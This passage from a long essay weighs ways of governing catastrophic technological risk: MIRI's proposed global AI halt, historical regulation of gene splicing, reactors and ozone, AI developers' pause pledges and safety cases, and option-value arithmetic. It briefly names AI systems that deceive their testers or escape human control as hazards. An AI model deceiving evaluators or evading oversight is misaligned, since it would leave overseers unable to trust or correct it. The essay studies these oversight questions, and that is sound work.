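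The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. When Scher and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in a conference volume in July, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

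### How prevention can entrench its mistakes

The people harmed by a mistaken ban are as hard to identify as those who die because a good drug was delayed, so the mistake is easy to miss. Officials can say that the ban worked if no disaster happens, and can ask for more power if one does. Nobody can rerun the same decades without the ban to check whether it worked.

Secrecy makes errors still harder to find. In Bostrom's example of the easy bomb, the government could not have told the public or the courts why it was closing physics departments without spreading the secret. He recalls that in the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published details of the hydrogen bomb despite a government legal challenge. The article's author argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. A ban on AI research would raise the same difficulty if the best evidence of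 a method's danger were a description of how to use it.

Critics of Bostrom add that a government able to stop dangerous research might not use its power to do so. States with ample power to correct obvious harms often make them worse, for example by subsidising fossil fuels. A world government with a duty to prevent catastrophe would also have a reason to stay in office by any means. It might treat dissent as a threat to humanity's safety, and hold back harmless inventions that could help its rivals. It might even develop the most dangerous weapons itself, to deter revolt. In some of history's deadliest events, governments killed or starved their own people.

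Competing states give people some protection from such errors, because citizens of a badly run country can see that others do better and sometimes move to them. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a destructive ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. This would be an irrecoverable failure even if nobody died, and would fit his 2002 definition of an existential risk.

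MIRI's plan would require much less surveillance than the panopticon, since inspectors would watch expensive chips and perhaps tens of thousands of specialists instead of eight billion people. Whether surveillance stayed this limited would depend on the research ban. If methods kept improving in secret, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or let the halt fail. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible.

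They also answer that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reply to someone who expects alignment to succeed. It matters less if alignment would probably fail, as MIRI believes, because the AI system would then obey nobody.

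### A ban's own critical try

The draft treaty says that a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. It contrasts this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most experts credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. Each of those failures was survivable. By Carlsmith's broad definition, relying on a halt is itself a critical try, because it means assuming that inspectors would find every dangerous project in time.

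If the chance of a successful evasion is *q* each year, independently of other years, the chance that a halt lasts *T* years without one is (1 − *q*)<sup>*T*</sup>. A halt would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years if *q* were 1 per cent, and about 55 per cent if *q* were 2 per cent. The risk of evasion would probably grow over time if banned research leaked out. A ban could also leave the work to the least careful people, since law-abiding companies would stop first.

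Governments would get some practice, however. If inspectors caught a smuggler with a thousand chips, they could find out how he had hidden them and close the gap. The proposal is to build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and openness, which would give governments more chances to learn in this way. These lessons might not help with a project that a major power hid from the beginning. A halt that collapsed would also be hard to restart, because by then there would be more chips in more places and each side would have caught the other cheating.

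### What would make a halt correctable

The main reply to fears of a permanent ban is that a halt has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If governments stop AI development and discover in ten years that it would have been safe, they can resume it, having lost ten years of benefits. They could not reverse the decision to let it continue if it killed everyone.

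A halt has this value only if people can end it. Suppose it would cut the chance of an irrecoverable AI failure from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the halt is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by less than six percentage points. Counting the lost benefits of AI lowers that limit further. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but some features of a ban clearly affect how easily people could correct it.

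American surveillance after the September 2001 attacks gives a rough idea of how well such features work. Congress widened the government's powers that October but set several of them to expire after about four years. It then renewed one of them, section 215 of the Patriot Act, several times, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A court approved the collection in secret, and the public learned of it only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked a court order. Seven months later an official oversight board reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress had to act because the section was due to expire again on 1 June, and on 2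 June it passed a law to end the bulk collection.

The expiry dates and the secret court did little for seven years because the public did not know about the programme. After the public found out, an open court and an expiry date helped to end it within two years. This suggests that published evidence matters most, since voters and open courts can't correct a policy they know nothing about. An AI halt would therefore need regular public reports on what inspectors had searched, which projects they had refused and why, with only the dangerous technical details left out. It would also need to protect people who report that enforcement has gone too far. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), another draft, would protect whistleblowers who report unlawful or dangerous AI development, but its wording does not cover an inspector who sees colleagues harassing a harmless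 laboratory.

Courts could stop officials from exceeding their powers, for instance by searching a home without good reason. They would be less useful for deciding whether 10<sup>24</sup> operations is the right limit, because judges usually defer to experts on such questions, and the best experts might work for the body that enforces the ban.

Expiry dates make supporters of a ban argue for it again, but they could be dangerous for an AI halt, because every country would know when the ban would lapse and have a reason to prepare for a race on that day. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A review that can change the rules without ending them all at once seems safer, and the 2023 draft provides for a conference at least once a year. MIRI's draft uses expiry on a smaller scale, for emergency changes to the computing limits. The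 head of its technical body could make such a change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.

The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto. Each would gather its own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. These arrangements would make it hard for either government to turn the system against the other, but they would give countries outside the council less protection if the two agreed. The veto would also make the halt harder to relax, because either government could keep a limit in place after everyone else had concluded it was mistaken.

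Bostrom suggests a more protective use of vetoes, in which several independent groups would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and each would see only the information it needed. Nielsen thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, rarely divides the work among people with different motives, and often faces no effective competition. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the NSA have done with what they know about people, though he doesn't offer them as models. He wants surveillance with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes while preserving people's liberties, but he has not yet worked out how to build it.

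A ban is also easier to end if the government says beforehand what would end it and someone can meet those conditions. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, until it had a new policy for reviewing such work. It adopted one in December 2017 and lifted the pause. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Almost fifty years later that condition was still unmet, mostly because of political disputes over where to put the waste.

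MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt could turn out like California's. Researchers can disagree for decades, so requiring broad agreement might let a stubborn minority prolong the halt. If leaders added unemployment to the list, the halt could outlast the danger that justified it. The conditions also conflict with Yudkowsky's argument that tests on weak systems cannot show how a much stronger one will behave, because nearly all the evidence about alignment during a halt would come from weak systems. The draft would let the technical body authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, subject to the two vetoes, but those runs could not safely go as far as superintelligence. Governments that fully accepted his argument could lift the halt only by relying on a theory that nobody had tested on a superintelligent system. They would need to agree at the start how much evidence for such a theory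 would be enough, because the people running the halt would later have an interest in asking for more.

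## Precaution built into trial and error

A government can let people try a dangerous technology under conditions that limit the damage a failure could do, then relax or tighten those conditions as it learns more. This is a middle course between banning the technology and waiting to see what goes wrong. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), two former assistants of Charles Lindblom, the defender of muddling through, studied it in detail in *Averting Catastrophe*. They asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite decades of dire warnings. They began by assuming that regulators had botched the job, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process", though seldom a complete one.

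### Making errors bearable

Morone and Woodhouse agreed with Lindblom that people handle complex problems mainly by making errors and correcting them. But they gave four reasons why this is hard with environmental hazards. A single policy can affect the whole globe and put billions of people at risk. Some damage is permanent or lasts for centuries, as when waste contaminates an underground water supply. Evidence of harm can come late. Scientists needed about 25 years to build a persuasive case against the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. Finally, there are too many hazards to watch, since American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals.

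Morone and Woodhouse thought that ordinary trial and error works when people can bear the errors and find out about them fairly soon. If a technology doesn't meet those conditions, they thought regulators should try to create them. They considered this more promising than working out the right policy beforehand, which takes information that nobody has.

They identified five strategies. Regulators first protect against the worst outcome, for example by containing an accident or banning the riskiest uses. When they don't know how bad a hazard is, they err on the side of caution, which may mean requiring those who want to go ahead to show that doing so is safe enough. They also test for dangers deliberately, learn from mishaps, and look at the gravest risks first. As they learn more, they tighten or relax the original precautions. The early precautions keep the harm small or lengthen *R*, the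 time before the harm becomes irreversible, while testing and monitoring shorten the response delay *D*.

One of their suggestions does not carry over to the most extreme risks. Where results come slowly, they recommend running several trials at once, as the Manhattan Project did with different ways of enriching uranium. That saves time when a failed trial costs only money, but running more trials adds to the danger if any trial could kill everyone.

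### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to using the whole system. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed putting DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium infected a laboratory worker, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they did. An international conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety rules the following February. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded the research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in June 1976.

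The guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. They sorted the rest by possible hazard and required stricter containment for the more hazardous ones. The most dangerous permitted experiments needed laboratories with air locks and systems for decontaminating the air. Biologists running these experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in case any escaped. They usually chose K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

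With these barriers in place, researchers divided the feared disaster into steps and tested each one. An organism would first have to escape, most likely inside a worker who had swallowed it. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Other researchers checked 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found the strain in their stools. An escaped organism would then have to spread. Of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories, only two involved any type of *E. coli*, and neither patient had passed it on.

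The organism would also have to be dangerous. The NIH funded a worst-case experiment in which investigators tried to make a harmful bacterium by inserting DNA from a virus, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone would have.

Some doubts remained because certain strains of *E. coli* could settle in the gut of someone taking antibiotics. Critics also pointed out that the one illness in the mice had arisen by a route that did not exist before gene splicing. But most experts thought the remaining risk was low, and the NIH relaxed its rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982. By the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment.

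A less flattering explanation is that biologists united to protect their work. Congress considered sixteen bills to regulate the research in 1977, and after that scientists voiced fewer doubts. The NIH was also regulating research it paid for. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet nuclear experts kept disagreeing in public. They accept that self-interest played some part, but think the main difference was that biologists could contain the worst case and test for it. Later experience supports them, since half a century of gene splicing has given people insulin and vaccines and caused no known epidemic.

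This approach will not suit every biological risk. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Researchers could test whether K-12 survived in the gut before they put anything dangerous into it, but testing a mirror bacterium would require first making the organism that people feared.

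### Reactors and chemicals

Nuclear regulators also started with containment. They put early reactors either in the Idaho desert or, nearer to cities, inside gas-tight shells. But reactors grew quickly. The largest one running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, and in 1966 utilities ordered 21 that were six times as powerful. Nobody could guarantee that a containment building would hold if the core of such a reactor melted. So from 1967, regulators relied mainly on preventing a meltdown, using wider safety margins and more backup systems.

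Regulators' work became much harder when they turned from containing meltdowns to preventing them. They now had to foresee every sequence of faults that could lead to a meltdown, rather than just the worst accident a containment building might face. They missed the sequence that occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and turned off the emergency cooling, and more than two hours passed before they understood what was wrong. Regulators had worried about large broken pipes and paid too little attention to small faults and human error. The public was still protected because the containment building, which regulators had stopped counting on, trapped most of the radioactive material that left the core.

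The nuclear record since then is mixed but better than many people feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It expects almost no radiation deaths from the 2011 Fukushima accident, partly because the authorities evacuated the area. The article counts about fifty deaths from that evacuation, but Japanese officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement. By the article's figures, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, so avoiding nuclear power may also have led to deaths where utilities burned coal instead.

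Regulators of toxic chemicals began with plain trial and error and added precautions later. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least ninety days before producing a new chemical. By 1984 the agency was receiving about 1,250 notices a year and had roughly a month of one employee's time for each. Manufacturers kept some information confidential in around half of them. The agency rejected fewer than 0.4 per cent outright, and Morone and Woodhouse could not tell whether companies had stopped proposing dangerous chemicals or the agency was failing to spot them.

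The tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market were a bigger problem, because the agency could examine only a few each year. They included some of the long-lasting compounds now called PFAS, which manufacturers had used since the mid-twentieth century in products such as non-stick pans. The EPA did not set national limits on PFAS in drinking water until 2024. People survived the error and eventually noticed it, but by then nearly every American had the chemicals in their blood.

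### Two threats to the atmosphere

Nobody can enclose the atmosphere in a containment building, and there is no second atmosphere to experiment on. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that fluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting upwards and destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Ozone levels vary so much from day to day that most scientists doubted measurements could confirm a loss smaller than about 5 per cent. The United States nevertheless banned most fluorocarbon sprays in 1978. It did not ban fluorocarbons in refrigerators, because manufacturers said they had no affordable substitute. Morone and Woodhouse approved of this as a cheap partial step that slowed any damage while research went on.

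The research then became falsely reassuring. Official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1983, and an EPA plan to limit total fluorocarbon production was never carried out. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Existing models had not predicted this, because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

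In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and they soon strengthened the agreement to phase them out. In a 2022 assessment, United Nations bodies projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Correction succeeded in this case, but slowly, and it depended on the ozone layer being able to recover and on manufacturers finding substitutes.

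Governments took no precautions against the greenhouse effect apart from paying for research. In the 1980s scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. Morone and Woodhouse complained that research on the subject had roughly tripled between 1979 and 1985 without narrowing this range. They wanted researchers to concentrate on questions that would affect policy, and to look for cheaper partial measures, such as controlling gases other than carbon dioxide.

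Later events supported their complaint. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed its likely range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees only in 2021, when the world had already warmed by more than one degree. A government that refused to act until scientists settled the number would have waited four decades.

### How much of the record was luck

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that the country's good record was due partly to regulators' strategies, partly to improvised fixes, and partly to luck, since nature had proved more resilient than anyone could reasonably have expected. They also warned that some of the harm might still be to come, because cancers can take twenty or thirty years to appear.

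Five cases are too few to show how large that part was. If each technology had independently had a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe, the country would still have had about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in all five cases. The authors also left out military technology, which they thought was probably more dangerous.

Morone and Woodhouse's claim that there had been no catastrophe is also open to question. They meant to study threats that might kill thousands of people a year. By their own account, chemicals at work and in consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused between 4 and 10 per cent of cancer deaths. Cancer was killing about 460,000 Americans a year in the mid-1980s, so these causes accounted for roughly 18,000 to 46,000 deaths a year. Many of those deaths were due to asbestos, mining and similar hazards, while Morone and Woodhouse were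 mainly concerned with newer synthetic chemicals. But a toll of that size is a catastrophe by most standards, even if spread over many places and years.

The details of the cases are better evidence than the overall record. Investigators could see how the containment building at Three Mile Island had held back the radioactive material, and biologists could show that the K-12 strain of E. coli died in the gut. These precautions worked for known reasons, though luck may have played a part elsewhere.

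### Collingridge's dilemma

By the time scientists were sure about global warming, most of the world's economy ran on fossil fuels. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, had described this kind of problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and resist change. American senators noticed the same problem in the 1970s with vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. Morone and Woodhouse recount that industries connected with it already accounted for 1 per cent of the country's output.

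*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against forty years of experience and finds it real but less crippling than he feared. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. They have also done well where research itself was the source of risk, and with reactors and airliners, where skilled organisations run a limited number of installations and build precautions into the equipment and training. They have struggled with new kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people react to a technology, and with technologies that amount to a vague and expanding set of abilities.

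General-purpose AI has all of those difficulties. A machine that deceives its testers is a new kind of hazard, and nobody can list everything a capable model might do. But AI shares one advantage with nuclear power. There are few places to watch, because only a few companies can train the most capable systems. The article also concedes that letting regulation lag and then catch up succeeds only if the environment can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses suddenly in the meantime.

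Collingridge's remedy was to assume that forecasts would fail and to choose technologies that stay easy to change. He favoured decisions whose errors people could find quickly and correct cheaply, which preserves option value. An electricity company that builds several small power stations can stop after the second if demand falls. A company that has spent ten years building one enormous station will want to run it whatever happens. For AI, his advice would favour offering models as online services over publishing their weights, and keeping hospitals and power grids able to work when someone switches the AI off.

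The remedy's weakness is that people have to pay for flexibility before they have any evidence that they will need it. A company that keeps its old system running as a backup has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The means of changing course also has to survive the failure, and on Viking 1 it didn't.

### Who can stop an AI trial

AI developers already use or propose several precautions of this kind. The precautions differ in who can stop a trial and on what evidence.

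In a staged release, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-2, the company decides whether to stop based on what users have done. But the first stage begins only after training, and often after the company's own staff have started using the system, so a dangerous system could cause harm before the release begins.

A capability threshold can apply earlier. The developer tests each model for a specified dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if the model has it. The NIH similarly required stronger containment for more hazardous experiments, but it began with strict rules and relaxed them when tests were reassuring, so a mistaken test for danger at the start would mostly have delayed research. With a threshold, lighter rules usually stay in place until a test detects the danger, so people are unprotected if the test misses it.

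A developer can reduce this problem by adding safeguards before it is sure they are needed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and deployment safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That is the second of Morone and Woodhouse's strategies, erring on the side of caution.

Safety cases go further, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and a regulator has to accept the argument before the platform can operate. OpenAI moved in this direction when it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and said it would resume only when it was confident it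 had additional safeguards. But OpenAI judged its own evidence, and its November proposal on thresholds did not settle how they would be enforced.

A company in that position has a strong reason to read doubtful evidence favourably. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar pattern that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters had analysed in fishing. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and political pressure leads officials to settle the doubt in favour of a bigger catch. The AI company would both judge the evidence and gain from a favourable judgement.

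Even an independent judge might not be able to tell whether the standard had been met. In 1982 the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed, as a safety goal, that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. For a plant with 200 people living within a mile, that meant no more than about one death from a reactor accident every 10,000 years. A hundred reactors would have had to run for centuries to show from experience that they met the goal. Engineers could instead estimate how often each valve or pump failed and combine the figures, but the answer would be wrong if they had overlooked a sequence of faults. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that such calculations are good for finding weak points but poor at proving that a reactor is safe enough.

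A safety case for a very powerful AI system would be weaker still, because nobody has decades of failure records for such systems like those the nuclear engineers had for their components. It might still be worth requiring, because writing it would force a developer to state its assumptions where others could challenge them, but it would be a poor reason for confidence that a critical try would succeed.

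Outsiders can challenge those assumptions more effectively if they see the evidence for themselves. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators from independent organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments around the world to cooperate.

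Evaluators inside a company could fill the gap that staged release leaves by examining unreleased systems. They would need enough time and staff, unlike the EPA employees with a month for each chemical, and they would need someone to act on what they found. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear plant and has the legal power to close one. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. An AI evaluator without such an agency behind it could warn the company and perhaps the public, but the company would decide whether to stop.

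### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This was the clearest voluntary trigger for a pause in the industry because the policy defined both the evidence and the response in advance.

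On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In its announcement, quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also blamed the lack of effective regulation. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

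Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps some precautions, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of them. These measures produce evidence about danger, but they don't commit the company to stop when the evidence is worrying. Anthropic can also change the rules easily, and had issued three further versions by 26 May.

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force. Morone and Woodhouse noticed the same difficulty with ozone, where a country that restricted a dangerous product hurt its own economy and did little to influence other countries. The American ban on sprays was still worthwhile because Americans used a large share of the world's fluorocarbons and could switch to other propellants. An AI company that pauses has no such advantage if its customers can immediately buy a similar model from a rival.

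But any developer can use this argument, including the most reckless one, and if they all accept it, nobody ever pauses. It also applies in the very situations people wanted the pledge for. A promise to stop is of little use if it binds a company only when the company loses nothing by stopping, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pledge.

This is only one case, and it is weaker evidence than a broken promise would be, because Anthropic changed its rule openly and in advance. Its decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 suggests that a company can keep to voluntary triggers when doing so takes money and effort. The trigger that did not last was the one that might have made Anthropic fall behind its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later in 2026, but only for limited periods and after something had visibly gone wrong.

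The biologists' moratorium of 1974 held because conditions were much easier than they are for AI companies. The biologists all stopped together, postponed only certain experiments, and had an agreed conference to wait for. Few of them stood to lose much money, and the agency that wrote the later rules also paid for their research. AI companies have no common funder that could set such rules, so a government would have to.

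GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such laws do not necessarily restore the trigger. California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

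## How much weight irreversibility should carry

A law could restore the trigger that Anthropic removed, but legislators would first have to decide how large a chance of irrecoverable failure should stop a developer. A risk that seems tolerable for a single trial may be reckless to take repeatedly, and a developer that survives one trial will usually want to run another.

### How small risks add up

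Suppose each trial of a technology independently has a 1 per cent chance of ruin, meaning irrecoverable failure. The chance of surviving 50 trials is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent. The chance of surviving 500 is below 1 per cent, and it tends to zero as the trials continue.

Now suppose the first trial has a 10 per cent chance of ruin, ten times as high as before, but people learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next. They then have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving for ever, because the product 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … levels off at about 0.81.

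With independent trials, each with a chance of ruin below one, long-run survival stays above zero only if the risks sum to a finite number. Risks that start at 10 per cent and keep halving add up to 20 per cent. Any constant risk, however small, adds up without limit, and so does a risk that falls too slowly. If the risk is 10 per cent divided by the trial number (10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3 and so on), the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero, but very slowly. The chance of surviving a thousand such trials is 47 per cent, and the chance of surviving a million is nearly one in four.

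Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that anyone who keeps taking the same tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. They conclude that policymakers must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

That conclusion is too strong. One of their examples is a risk of one in ten thousand. A society that took such a risk once a year would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which is plenty of time to stop taking the risk or reduce it. Eventual ruin is also not certain if the risk might be zero. Suppose people think a process is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 2 per cent chance of ruin each time. The average risk is again 1 per cent, but the chance of surviving fifty trials is 68 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when the risk is known to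 be 1 per cent. The chance of survival also never drops below 50 per cent, however many trials there are.

Still, the argument is right that approving risks one at a time is dangerous. A government that allows one project a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, accepts almost a 10 per cent chance of ruin over a century, though each approval may look reasonable. For AI, the cumulative risk depends heavily on whether the risk falls from one generation of systems to the next. Christiano gives reasons to think it could, if developers learn from each system before building a slightly stronger one. Yudkowsky fears that each generation will bring problems that didn't appear in the last one.

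### What waiting is worth

Irreversibility matters even when nobody's survival is at stake. A government that clears a forest for farmland cannot get the forest back if its plants turn out to be valuable, but one that keeps the forest can still clear it later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses this advantage. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent.

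Their argument doesn't depend on disliking risk. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has this extra value even for someone who cares only about average results, as long as the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and waiting brings new information.

Suppose a project gains 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 300. Going ahead now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, so a government that had to go ahead today or give up should go ahead. Now suppose it can wait for a conclusive test, but the delay cuts the gain to 90. It will go ahead only if the result is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average. This case favours a temporary halt of the kind MIRI wants, provided that research during the halt can show which outcome to expect.

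The test does not have to be conclusive. If it caught only a fifth of bad projects and never rejected a good one, waiting would still be worth 24.

If officials can withdraw a failing project at a total loss of 20, acting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than waiting for the conclusive test. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it offers a model as an online service that it can restrict later. This calculation assumes that someone notices the failure and stops the project before the loss exceeds 20.

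Waiting is worth much less if people can learn only by acting. If delay reduces both the gain and the loss by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 270 = 18, which is less than the 20 from acting now. (If the loss stays at 300, waiting is worth only 12.) Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that information in Arrow and Fisher's model arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But doctors can learn a drug's side effects in patients only by giving it to them. Such cases support Wildavsky's complaint that demanding proof before trial can prevent people from ever getting the proof.

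But it supports him only while the possible loss is moderate. If the loss is 1,000, acting now is worth −120, and waiting without learning doesn't help. The best choice is then to leave the project alone until someone finds another way to learn about it. Yudkowsky views superintelligence similarly, because he thinks the decisive test would itself be the disaster.

A small trial can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose a trial a tenth the size of the project has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 30, and reveals how the rest would turn out. If it succeeded, the remaining nine tenths would go ahead, but the delay would reduce their gain from 90 to 81. The whole plan would be worth 0.8 × (10 + 81) − 0.2 × 30, or about 67. The same reasoning underlies the staged safeguards that Morone and Woodhouse recommend. It works only if the danger shrinks with the size of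 the trial and the lesson holds for the full project. A small release of an engineered virus might be as dangerous as a large one, and a test on a weak AI system might not show how a stronger one would behave.

Option value is a reason to wait, but it can be outweighed. *Quasi-option value* (1987), the published version of Fisher and Hanemann's paper, says that people often confuse the value of the information with the overall benefit of preservation. Information that arrives by itself always has some value, but the loss from delay may be greater. If the project had only a 1 per cent chance of failing, for example, acting now would be worth 96 and waiting for the conclusive test would be worth 89. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than other questions, such as how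 to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### Rules that give more weight to the worst case

Losses of 300 or 1,000 are losses that someone survives to bear. Many people think that averages are the wrong guide when a failure could end humanity, and they favour some form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before a serious harm is proven. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The words "cost-effective" leave room for governments to weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

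The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a stronger rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when the possible results of a technology are very large and forecasts of them conflict, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Jonas compared technology with evolution, which works in small steps and so can tolerate countless mistakes. He thought modern technology takes enormous steps, and that a society soon comes to depend on them and is no longer free to reverse them.

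Jonas also had a moral reason, which doesn't depend on the odds. He argued that a person may gamble his own money, and perhaps his own life, but nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, because that would include people who never agreed to the bet and people not yet born. He allowed that a statesman might risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to make it richer or more glorious, because people must avoid the greatest evil to live but don't need to attain the greatest good.

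Taleb and colleagues reach a similar rule from probability theory. They would require those who want to act to show that safety is nearly certain, but only when the harm could spread through an entire system and destroy it. They leave other risks to ordinary risk management. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but his mistake doesn't cause other people to step into the road, and some of them may learn from it. Taleb and colleagues say progress has always come from tinkering where mistakes are bounded, which is close to Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses.

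"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) treats ruin as an infinite harm because it is permanent, so within the limits the paper sets, no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. The paper applies this rule to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and can't be recalled once they spread, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident stays comparatively local.

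The paper's discussion of modified crops shows how hard it is to decide which risks are genuine. It explains how a modified gene could spread everywhere and warns that one flaw could affect food supplies and health across the world, but it says much less about how this would lead to ruin. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 gave a more specific reason for alarm by explaining why immune systems might fail to stop such an organism.

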